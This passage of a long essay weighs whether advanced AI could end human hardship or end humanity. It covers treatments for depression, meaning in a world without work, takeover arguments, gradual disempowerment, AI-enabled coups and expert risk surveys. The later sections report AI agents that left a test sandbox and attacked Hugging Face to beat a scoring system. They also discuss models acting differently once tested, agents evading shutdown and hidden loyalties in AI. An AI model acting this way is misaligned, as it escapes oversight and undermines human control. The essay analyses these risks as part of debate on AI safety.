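- They could measure and adjust the activity of individual brain cells and circuits.
- They could use what they have learned about artificial neural networks to understand what goes wrong in real ones.
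- They could develop better therapy, including an "AI coach" that helps people every day.

He expects conditions that affect the structure of the brain, such as psychopathy, to be harder to treat. He also expects treatments for everyday problems like anger and poor focus, and thinks moments of joy or inspiration could fill much more of people's lives. This last possibility is close to Pearce's raised baseline.

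Amodei used to build probes for studying small groups of neurons, but he says he is no expert in psychiatric disease. It helps his case that a trial can show within weeks whether a drug improves someone's mood, while one for preventing Alzheimer's takes years. But doctors still can't identify depression from a scan or a blood test, and people with the same diagnosis may have different illnesses. Because a typical antidepressant's benefit is 0.3 standard deviations, a trial also needs about 180 patients in each group, by the formula given earlier, though a treatment that worked far better would need far fewer.

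Deep brain stimulation shows how hard it is to intervene directly. A surgeon places electrodes in the brain, and a device in the chest sends pulses to them. In 2005, Helen Mayberg and colleagues reported that four of six people with very severe depression had improved. In a larger trial, surgeons implanted electrodes in 90 patients, but only 60 had them switched on at first. After six months, 20% of patients with active stimulation and 17% of the others had responded, and the company had stopped the trial early. Two years after surgery, when everyone's device was on, about half had responded. The treatment may work slowly, or doctors may have needed time to find the right settings, but without a comparison group, it is also possible that these patients would have recovered anyway. Even if the treatment works, doctors are unlikely to offer brain surgery to more than a small fraction of people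 with depression.

AI therapy could reach far more people. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI, which they had built and named Therabot. They recruited 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder, gave about half of them Therabot for four weeks, and put the rest on a waiting list. Depression scores fell by about 6 points on a 27-point scale among those using Therabot, compared with about 2.6 points among those waiting. Anxiety and worries about eating also eased.

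That is a large benefit for four weeks, but people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing. Comparing Therabot with a human therapist or an ordinary chatbot would be more informative. Results may also be worse without the staff who read the conversations. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate messages from Therabot. Mental health apps in general have smaller effects, about 0.28 standard deviations for depression across 176 trials.

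Most people who talk to an AI about their troubles use a general chatbot that nobody is supervising. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and other universities tested how chatbots handled someone who had just lost a job and asked for the tallest bridges in New York, and some listed the bridges. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with clear signs of suicidal planning or intent. A badly designed system could do a lot of harm at that scale, though the estimate doesn't mean that ChatGPT made these people suicidal.

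Even excellent AI therapy would leave much depression unrelieved. In trials of therapy with human therapists, symptoms fall by half or more in about 41% of patients, compared with around 17% of those who get usual care. An AI that matched the average therapist and cost almost nothing would greatly help countries with hardly any therapists, but most patients would still need further treatment.

### Would removing suffering be a mistake?

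The children in Pakistan show that pain protects people. Pearce replies that another signal could protect them without hurting. The British surgeon Paul Brand tried to build such a signal for leprosy patients, who lose feeling in their hands and feet and then injure them. He and his colleagues connected pressure sensors in gloves and socks to lights or buzzers, but patients ignored the warnings when they were busy. When the team used electric shocks instead, patients switched the system off before doing anything that might trigger one. Brand concluded that the signal had to be unpleasant and out of the patient's control.

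His experience is a serious argument against abolishing all pain, though a modern device might prevent injuries in other ways, for example by making the hand let go. It is a much weaker argument for keeping chronic pain, which often continues for years after it has stopped being a useful warning. Reducing pain, or ending it once the patient has heeded the warning, would prevent most of the suffering with much less risk than abolishing pain entirely.

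Grief is different because it seems to be part of loving someone. A widower who took a pill and felt cheerful at the funeral might worry that he had never cared. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* compares this kind of thinking with the nineteenth-century doctors who defended the pain of childbirth as healthy, and with an 1847 claim that pain was vital to surgery. The comparison is a good warning against finding a purpose in whatever we can't avoid, but it doesn't settle whether grief is worth keeping, because labour pain isn't about the baby the way grief is about the dead person.

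George Bonanno and colleagues followed 205 older people from before their husband or wife died, and nearly half had little depression before or after the death. Their marriages didn't seem any worse than other people's. So people can love someone without grieving deeply when they die, and a treatment that prevented months of despair needn't remove the sadness. Some people would still refuse it, and they may have good reason to want to feel the full loss.

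Other critics worry that an altered mood wouldn't be authentic. The reply is that nobody chose their natural mood either, and some people on antidepressants say they feel like themselves for the first time. A more troubling problem is that technology that lets people choose their mood can also let others overrule them. A German man who had deep brain stimulation for anxiety and compulsions found that a higher setting made him happier than he needed to be to function. He asked to keep it a little higher than his doctors advised, and they refused.

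Amodei thinks it would be wrong to force people to accept new technologies, but people can face pressure without being forced. If employers prefer workers who never feel low, people who refuse treatment could lose work. Parents who choose an embryo for its temperament also decide for a child who can't object, though Pearce's supporters can answer that parents already pass on their genes without asking. The worry about authenticity therefore seems weaker than the worry about control, which laws against coercion would only partly address.

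The objection with the widest consequences is that contented people may put up with injustice. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the government hands out a drug called soma to keep people content and obedient. Amodei expects the opposite, because authoritarian leaders rely on fear and resentment, and people with better mental health are less likely to support them. But that is a correlation, and it may partly reflect education or income. Other evidence suggests that keeping people cheerful might help a ruler stay in power. George Ward found that European governments did better in elections when voters were more satisfied with their lives, and surveys recorded a sharp fall in wellbeing in Egypt and Tunisia before the uprisings of 2011, even though both economies had been growing.

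Curing depression shouldn't make people less likely to protest injustice, since depressed people often lack the energy to protest. Raising everyone's baseline mood is riskier. Pearce can argue that people whose mood still responded to events would notice injustice and prefer to end it. But protest can mean prison or death, and people who already felt good might not think it worth the risk. The danger would be greatest if a government or a single company controlled the treatment and could adjust it after people had come to depend on it.

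## Whether life without need would still be worth living

If the first four conditions all held, people would be rich, healthy and seldom miserable. Some critics think this would only replace one human condition with another, in which people have nothing they need to do. Keynes wrote in 1930 that nobody could look forward to an age of leisure "without a dread".

These critics agree that hunger and disease are bad, but they think having to deal with them also gives life structure. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), Bostrom compares necessity to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. Someone who has to pay rent gets up in the morning, learns a trade and meets colleagues, and might not do any of this otherwise.

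### From no job to no use

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) builds up to the problem in stages, which can be illustrated with exercise. In a post-scarcity world, a woman who runs to keep fit can afford a coach, but she may still have to fit her runs around a job. In a post-work world, machines do her job and she can run all day. She still has a practical reason to run, because nobody else can get fit for her. That reason disappears in a post-instrumental world, where tiny robots could condition her muscles while she sleeps. If she also runs to lift her mood, a drug could do that instead. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* describes a final stage, "plastic utopia", in which people can reshape their own bodies and minds, so she could switch off her wish to run.

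Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and the loss of other reasons for effort, such as exercise and study, "deep redundancy". Deep redundancy may be a long way off. Studying would become pointless only if AI could write knowledge straight into the brain. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom says this would require reading up to trillions of connections between brain cells, working out what they encode, and changing them without damaging anything else. People alive today are therefore much more likely to lose their jobs to machines than to lose their reasons to exercise or study.

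Parenting is a harder case, because a child's welfare is at stake. Bostrom writes that a superintelligent AI could build "a perfect parent substitute", one that never loses its temper. A father who insisted on putting his daughter to bed himself might then be harming her slightly for his own satisfaction. But Bostrom told Bi that continuing an existing relationship has some value of its own, even if a robot could fill the role better. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, adds that much of what parents do meets small needs, and that it may be acceptable to do it slightly worse in order to do it oneself. This seems right for bedtime stories, but it would be harder to defend if the robot were much better at noticing that a child was ill.

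### What would be left to value

For a world without jobs, Bostrom wants schools to stop preparing children mainly for work and to teach them to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. For the post-instrumental world, he offers five things that could still make life good:

- Pleasure, which could be far more intense than anything people feel now. He thinks people dismiss it too quickly and that it may matter most.
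- Rich experience, such as seeing great beauty or understanding a deep truth.
- Activity that people value for its own sake.
- Artificial purpose, meaning a goal people set themselves so that they have something to pursue. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she has made it part of the goal to use a club.
- Ties to other people and to traditions. A best man could have an AI write his speech, but the couple wanted to hear from him.

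He also suspects that people would notice reasons for acting that they now overlook, such as honouring their ancestors, just as stars become visible after sunset.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could read a weightlifter's genes and training plan and predict exactly what he would lift in two years, a contest would have no suspense. This is a good argument about watching elite sport, but it matters less to participants, since most marathon runners already know they won't win. Alexander also finds some of the purposes Bostrom proposes gimmicky. One friend could give another a real reason to climb Everest by arranging to be sad unless the other climbed it, but few people would find that satisfying.

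Even a pleasant and busy life might lack meaning. In a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, Matthew Hammerton (2024) discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life has to produce something of value in the world, which nobody could do if human effort were entirely redundant. Bostrom answers that loving and appreciating good things may be enough for a meaningful life. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never defends a way of weighing lost meaning against the pleasure people would gain, and without one it is hard to tell whether the exchange is worthwhile. The comparison also has to include the end of suffering, which Bostrom thinks might be reason enough by itself to accept the loss.

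In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that Bostrom's book focuses on what academics in rich Western countries would enjoy, and offers little to people who care most about honour, conquest or having many descendants. He also thinks people like us are unlikely to stay in control of such a world, which is a doubt about the fifth condition.

### Labour, games and boredom

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Hannah Arendt distinguished labour, the endless tasks that keep people alive, from work, which makes lasting things such as tables and buildings. She ranked both below action, which meant speaking and acting among other people, especially in politics. She thought modern societies had come to treat nearly everything people do as a way of making a living. She therefore warned that automation would create "a society of laborers without labor", whose members would be freed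 from the only activity they still knew how to value.

Arendt thought people had forgotten what freedom from toil was for, though she didn't think toil was good for them. Politics might survive automation better than most jobs. Even if an AI could write better laws, a citizen who speaks at a public meeting also shows others who she is, and Arendt valued that in itself. Alexander suggests that people in utopia would still have plenty to argue about. For example, they might set aside mountains where no machine would rescue climbers, and would then have to decide what to do when a climber changed his mind and called for help.

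The Irish philosopher John Danaher is much keener to see work disappear. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, because employers control so much of their lives, jobs are often insecure, and many people dislike what they do. But he worries that machines which also think and choose for us would leave us passive. We could merge with the machines to stay useful, but Danaher thinks this could preserve much of what is wrong with work, including the competition. He prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people pursue skills, friendships and games, and little of practical importance depends on how well they do.

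He borrows much of this from the Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits, whose book *The Grasshopper* (1978) defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Suits imagined a utopia in which machines supply everything people want, including knowledge. A man who gets bored there can take up carpentry and build a house, but nobody needs the house, so building it is a game. A scientist who refuses to look up the answer in a computer is also playing a game. Suits concluded that people would have nothing left to do but play games, so the ideal life consists of playing them.

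Bernard Suits also saw how a life of games could go wrong. At the end of *The Grasshopper*, the Grasshopper has a vision of people who can't bear to think that their lives are only games. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better and that solved problems need solving again. Eventually they ban the machines and forget that they ever had a choice.

Chess is somewhat reassuring, because it has become more popular than ever since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But Jason Polak, a reader of Lederman's essay, pointed out that spectators want to see a person play or jump, while people who buy a novel or use a theorem mostly want the product. A chess player can therefore keep an audience more easily than a mathematician.

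In 1973, the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that anyone who lived long enough, even without aging, would also grow bored with life. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who took an elixir at 42 and has stayed that age for 300 years. Everything now bores her, and she refuses another dose and dies. In his view, if a person's character stays the same, they will eventually have done everything that could interest someone like them. If it changes completely, they have little reason to care about the stranger they will become.

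The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that only some pleasures wear out. Someone may want to climb a particular mountain only once, but good food, music and sex stay enjoyable if one leaves enough time between them. Bostrom similarly suggests that the 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one from a century earlier. People also change a great deal between 10 and 70, and few 10-year-olds would choose to die young to avoid changing. Fischer's argument seems more convincing, though a life of repeated pleasures may lack the ambition that Williams thought gave people a reason to go on. But Williams was writing about life without end, and even he thought death was usually bad for people who still had things they wanted to do. His heroine was 342, more than twice the age Amodei hopes for.

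### Grief at being surpassed

Lederman wrote his essay in 2025. For two and a half years before that, about once a week, he had what he calls fits of dread at the thought that everyone might lose their job. He grew up believing that making a discovery was one of the best things a person could do. If machines discover everything first, nobody will be able to live a life of discovery.

Lederman tests this belief with a thought experiment about penicillin. If we learned that aliens had discovered it thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because he still saved people's lives. Lederman concludes that a discovery's effects matter more than being the first to make it. Another worry is that machines would also take over the work of saving people. He agrees that helping others is good in itself and that losing the chance to do it would be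 a real loss. But he calls it narcissism to regret the end of other people's suffering because you can no longer be a hero.

He thinks a world where work is no longer needed could be much better overall, but that he would still have reason to grieve for the old one. He compares this loss to what has happened in the Italian valley where his wife's parents live, whose dialects have separate words for boiled, dried and seasoned chestnuts. Young people there no longer speak these dialects. The old people miss what has gone but don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

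This distinction answers much of the objection, because someone can dread a change that would be good. It is less comforting for people who would have to live through the change. Lederman expects his grandchildren to adapt but isn't sure he could. The Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost to Google's AlphaGo in 2016, said it felt as if his entire world was collapsing, and he retired three years later. Better hobbies wouldn't solve another problem Lederman fears, that people will no longer understand the most important projects of their time well enough to feel part of them.

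In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson describes two main fears. The first is that the gains will leave many people behind for a long time, as they did during Engels' pause. The second is that incomes will rise while the institutions and customs that give people purpose, status and company fail to keep up.

Money probably won't supply purpose by itself. Stevenson cites a survey of 132 countries in which people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this difference vanished once they accounted for religion, so we needn't conclude that poverty makes life meaningful. Japan's government asks people to rate their *ikigai*, roughly what makes life worth living, from 0 to 10. Richer people report a little more of it, but it is much more closely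 linked to volunteering and community life. The link could run both ways, since people who feel their lives have a point may be more inclined to volunteer.

Stevenson's most interesting precedent is housework. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners took over much of what housewives did, but at first people expected cleaner homes, and in 1965 American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework. Betty Friedan had described in 1963 how empty many of them felt. Stevenson says the solution was to find women new roles. For many, though, the new role was a paid job, and the share of American women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century. If machines did the paid jobs too, people would have to find purpose elsewhere.

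### How people live without a job

In 2009, Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined more than 300 studies and found that 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people with jobs. Studies that followed the same people over time showed that losing a job caused part of the difference. Free time did not seem to help. When the mill closed in the Austrian village of Marienthal around 1930, people had far more time to read, but borrowing from the village library fell by about half within two years, even though the library had stopped charging. Marie Jahoda, one of the researchers who studied the village, later argued that a job provides a timetable, social contact, status and a shared goal as well as pay.

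But an unemployed person in Marienthal had lost his income and his standing together, in a society that expected men to work. Several later studies separate these losses. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, even though their days hardly changed and they didn't become much richer. Apparently, being pensioners instead of failed workers helped them a great deal. Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive used a Swiss vote on cutting unemployment benefits to measure how strongly each community believed that people should work, and found that unemployed people were less satisfied where that belief was stronger.

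Unemployed people are also unhappy partly because everyone else is busy. Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim found that unemployed Americans' moods improve at weekends nearly as much as workers' moods do, presumably because their friends and families are free. If nobody had a job, every day could be like a weekend, though people would have to organise the clubs and meals that workplaces and schools now organise for them.

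Unemployment is therefore a poor guide to a world in which nobody needs a job. Retirement is a better one, and The Economist adds the lives of aristocrats, monks and athletes, who also do little that others need. Stevenson cites research in which low-income workers felt more purpose after they retired. One reader of Lederman's essay wrote that he had spent over four years of retirement on films, video games and books, didn't look for meaning, and was happy. Retirement's effects on health are mixed. Retiring early seems to have raised the risk of an early death among Austrian men in manual jobs and lowered it among Swedish army officers. Choice probably matters too, since people pushed out by their employers tend to do worse than people who wanted to leave.

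Lottery winners show what people do when they can choose whether to work. Richard Arvey and colleagues surveyed 117 winners in Ohio, and about 85% of them had kept working. In Sweden, David Cesarini and colleagues found that winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1.1% of the prize, or $11,000 for a prize of $1 million. American winners seem to cut back more, by about 50 cents of earnings for each extra dollar of unearned income. Most prizes are too small to live on for life, so many of these people still needed a salary. Those who didn't may have kept working because they liked it, but they also lived among people who respected workers and were at work all day themselves. Stigma makes joblessness look worse than it would be in a world without jobs, and it may also make winners look more attached to work than they would be there.

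Retired people and lottery winners still depend on other people's work, and most retired people can look back on decades of being useful. Their experience is a reasonable guide to how a 50-year-old might cope if machines took over her job and she kept her income, but not to how someone who had never expected to be needed would turn out.

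## How this could be the last generation in the other sense

The fifth condition is that humanity survives and stays in control of its future, because people can't enjoy a life of plenty otherwise. This condition could fail if AI systems took control against everyone's wishes, if people gradually handed control to them, or if a small group used AI to rule everyone else. Humanity could also survive into a world with more suffering than this one, which would defeat the purpose of the last-generation claim even if nobody died.

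### Losing control of AI

The starkest argument comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In outline, it has four steps:

1. AI can become far more capable than people, because human intelligence isn't a ceiling.
2. Engineers don't write a modern AI's goals into its code. They adjust billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, and they can't read from those numbers what it will aim for later.
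3. Whatever its goals are, an AI could usually pursue them better with more computers and energy, and with nobody able to switch it off.
4. An AI much more capable than people would succeed if it tried to get these things, and people would die as it used up what they need to live.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the second step to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* describes another of the book's worries, that an AI able to rewrite itself might not keep the goals its makers gave it. MIRI's Aaron Scher, quoted in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), limits the warning to AI built with "our current methods and our current understanding".

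Amodei accepts much of this. He agrees that training is more like growing something than building it, and he thinks millions of AI geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to. They wouldn't need bodies, because they could control existing robots or get people to act for them.

Amodei objects to the third step, which he says assumes that an AI pursues one narrow goal and treats everything else as a means to it. Real models learn from human writing and pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities. Further training then selects among these and can teach a model how to do a job as well as what to achieve. An AI that has learned to behave like a conscientious accountant may be no more likely to rob a bank than a real accountant is. The step also has a logical gap, because even if more computers would help an AI prove a theorem, overthrowing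 every government to get them isn't necessarily its best plan.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, replies that Amodei mostly appeals to his own experience of building AI, and should give specific reasons for expecting the argument to fail. He also complains that Amodei makes his opponents easier to dismiss by having them say that AI will "inevitably" seek power. This seems fair. Amodei gives good reasons not to be 95% sure of disaster, but those reasons are much less reassuring to someone who puts the risk at 10%.

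Amodei considers a milder version of the argument plausible. Models already behave in strange, unintended ways, and a few of those behaviours could be persistent and destructive. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat the other players. It might also behave well in tests but differently afterwards.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the argument into six premises and estimated how likely each was to be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones held.

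| Premise | Chance |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands its situation and has advanced abilities | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making something unsafe that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
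| That loss is a catastrophe for humanity's whole future | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022. The first two premises are closer to certain now than they were in 2021, and if they were certain, the other four would give about 10%. The result depends most on the two premises he put at 40%, and people disagree greatly about them. Reviewers who worked through the same premises reached totals from far below 1% to over 77%, with Soares's the highest.

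Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, doubt the fifth premise most. They argue that a capable AI doesn't necessarily have power. Even if an AI's goals are wrong, a company can limit what it can access and check its work, as banks do with their staff.

This year's incidents are a problem for that reply. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had first left the isolated environment of their hacking test. The researchers running the test didn't know, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. Other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that outside investigators found about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Those that joined the attack did so mainly to learn how the scoring worked and beat the test.

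The agents took a harmful, unauthorised step to do better at their task, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. The incident also shows that a leading company can fail to contain its own systems. But the agents were taking a hacking test, so their hacking is less surprising than it would have been if they had been booking flights. They seem to have been seeking a better score rather than lasting power, and people stopped them.

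A real loss of control would require agents to keep going after their makers tried to shut them down. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thinks agents might do this by earning money, renting their own computers and spreading across networks, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

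One reason for the short timescale is that AI may now be speeding up its own development, which would leave less time to find and fix mistakes. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. But Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Even most people who fear an AI takeover think it is more likely to be years away than months.

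### Handing over control bit by bit

Humanity could also lose control even if no AI tries to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't run without them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and films need people to make and watch them.

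Suppose AI does each of these jobs better and more cheaply. A firm replaces its managers, a ministry lets AI draft its rules, and people get most of their news and company from chatbots. Each change looks sensible, and anyone who refuses it falls behind competitors who accept it. The changes also reinforce one another. Companies with hardly any human staff can win laws that favour more automation by paying for lobbying and persuasive media. By the time people want to reverse course, they may have nothing left to bargain with. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the paper's description of social systems "each individually moving away from human influence and control".

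One of its authors, David Krueger, thinks this has begun. He points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people already delegate life-or-death decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war.

The obvious objection is that voters would notice and stop this. They could require human judges and officers, tax the machines, or keep a share of the profits. AI might help them, since a citizen with a loyal AI adviser would understand a budget or a planning law far better than most people do now. Kulveit and colleagues therefore have to explain why voters would fail to act for decades. Their best explanation is competition between countries, because a country that insisted on slow human decisions might lose trade or a war to one that didn't. That makes the argument plausible, but governments sometimes give up an advantage to keep control, as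 with rules on nuclear weapons.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil. They argue that a government funded by oil doesn't need educated and productive citizens, so it has less reason to look after them. Likewise, a government that gets its money from data centres and its security from robots may stop paying for schools, hospitals or a basic income.

Equatorial Guinea fits the comparison well. Oil made it one of the richest countries in Africa per person from the late 1990s, but most of its people stayed poor, and the same president has ruled since 1979. The political scientist Michael Ross found that since about 1980, dictatorships with a lot of oil have been much less likely than others to become democracies. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that oil didn't generally make them less democratic.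 Oil and dictatorship may often go together for other reasons, such as a government that was already weak before anyone found oil.

Norway is the standard counterexample. Its oil fund is worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per resident, yet Norway is still one of the world's best-run democracies. It had universal suffrage and an honest civil service for decades before it found oil in 1969. Its example is encouraging for countries that already have good institutions when powerful AI arrives, but such institutions can still fail. Venezuela had been a democracy for 40 years when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, and oil money later helped him weaken its courts and opposition.

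Norway is also a limited test because it still needs its people, most of whom work outside the oil industry and pay ordinary taxes. The Gulf monarchies come closer, since oil pays for most of what their governments do. They treat their citizens generously but give far less to the foreign workers who do most of the labour and whom they can send home. The generosity may also depend partly on rulers' fear of revolt, which robot police would reduce. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia promised its people about $130 billion in new spending.

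The military part of the argument has some historical support too. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that democracies raised taxes on the rich most sharply when they fought wars with mass armies, apparently because people thought the rich should sacrifice something if the poor were being sent to fight. A country defended by drones wouldn't have that reason to tax the rich.

The oil comparison suggests that governments can neglect people they don't need, but not that they will. The comparison is most worrying for countries that are already badly governed, where most of the world's poorest people live.

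### A small group takes power

A dictator needs many helpers, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev's government, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. A president could replace soldiers and officials with machines that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the government then buys. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover.

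Once in power, such a group would be hard to remove. Robot soldiers wouldn't defect, and AI could read every message in the country. Death has ended many dictatorships, including Stalin's in 1953, but if medicine stopped ageing, a ruler could stay in power indefinitely. The ruler might share the cures and the wealth, but could take them away at any time.

To take over, a small group needs a large lead over everyone else, or control of armed forces that have already handed much of their work to machines. Experts disagree about whether such a lead is likely. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, 46% expected only a few actors to be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to. If the majority is right, rivals could use their own AI to resist a takeover. But terrorists might then get frontier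 AI too, and Amodei lists their use of AI for mass destruction as a separate danger.

Protecting against one danger can therefore make another worse. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an AI takeover, and told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". If governments responded to MIRI's warning by allowing only one or two closely guarded laboratories, those laboratories would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to seize power. Less risky protections include training military AI to refuse illegal orders, letting outsiders inspect it for hidden loyalties, and making sure no single person can command it.

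*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in late 2025. They put the chance that the centralisation of power would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at more than 10%, even with practical safeguards. But a catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than a permanent dictatorship.

### Surviving with more suffering

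Living under a permanent dictatorship could be worse than today's hardships. If the government could keep prisoners alive indefinitely, it could punish them for just as long. Most rulers have little to gain from cruelty on that scale, particularly if they face no opposition, so this is probably one of the less likely outcomes. Suffering that people cause without noticing or caring may be more likely.

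Farming is the most worrying precedent. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them from factory farms, and the number has risen as people have become richer. Abundance has greatly increased suffering among animals whose interests carry little weight with the people who profit from them.

AI systems could be in a similar position if they can suffer. Suppose 10 million copies of an AI ran at ten times human speed and were miserable for 1% of the time. If a faster mind has proportionately more experience, that would equal the suffering of

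$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \times 0.01 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

people who never had a moment's relief. Companies could run far more copies than this, and nobody outside would see anything wrong.

Nobody knows whether a computer can feel anything, and this is the weakest part of the argument. Some philosophers think experience depends on how a system processes information, so a computer organised in the right way would have experiences. Others think it depends on a living body, in which case a computer could imitate pain perfectly without feeling it. Asking the AI doesn't help much, since models learn to talk about feelings from human writing, and companies can train them to claim or deny having any.

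*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed 67 experts, most of whom thought computers with experiences were at least 50% likely by 2050. Many expected that within a decade of the first such computer, these minds could together have as much capacity for happiness and suffering as billions of people. People who study digital minds are probably more inclined than others to believe in them, so these figures may be too high.

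Engineers might be able to design digital minds that enjoy their work or have no feelings at all. That would be easier than changing human biology in the way Pearce proposes. But engineers would need to know which designs produce suffering, and companies would have to care enough to pay for the safer ones.

### What researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts runs the largest regular survey of AI researchers. It published its latest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues and got 2,052 responses (10%). The group analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

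For one question, researchers estimated how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Researchers' estimates vary widely around the median. In the 2023 survey, about 5% of researchers gave 0% and about 5% gave 70% or more (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The mean that year was already 16.2%, so average opinion changed much less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of them move up to the next round number.

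"Disempowerment" could cover a gradual loss of power as well as a violent takeover, so 10% isn't the researchers' estimate of the chance that everyone dies. The term probably leaves out most dictatorships, because some humans would still be in charge. This version of the question also had no deadline.

AI Impacts has also asked researchers to divide 100% among five long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. Mantic (2024) reproduces the options, which range from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. In 2022 the median researcher gave 10% to the best option and 5% to the worst. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists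 gave at least 5% to an extremely good one. Many researchers therefore take both senses of "last generation" seriously.

Only 10% of the people invited responded, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey as alarmist, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends its methods. Researchers at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

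*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, and Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since someone can see a 10% risk of disaster and still worry more about something happening now. In the AI Impacts survey, around 70% were seriously concerned about authoritarian governments using AI to control people, compared with 46% for powerful AI with the wrong goals.

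Skilled forecasters seem to give lower estimates of the risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while forecasters with excellent track records put it at 0.38%. But those track records come from questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction.

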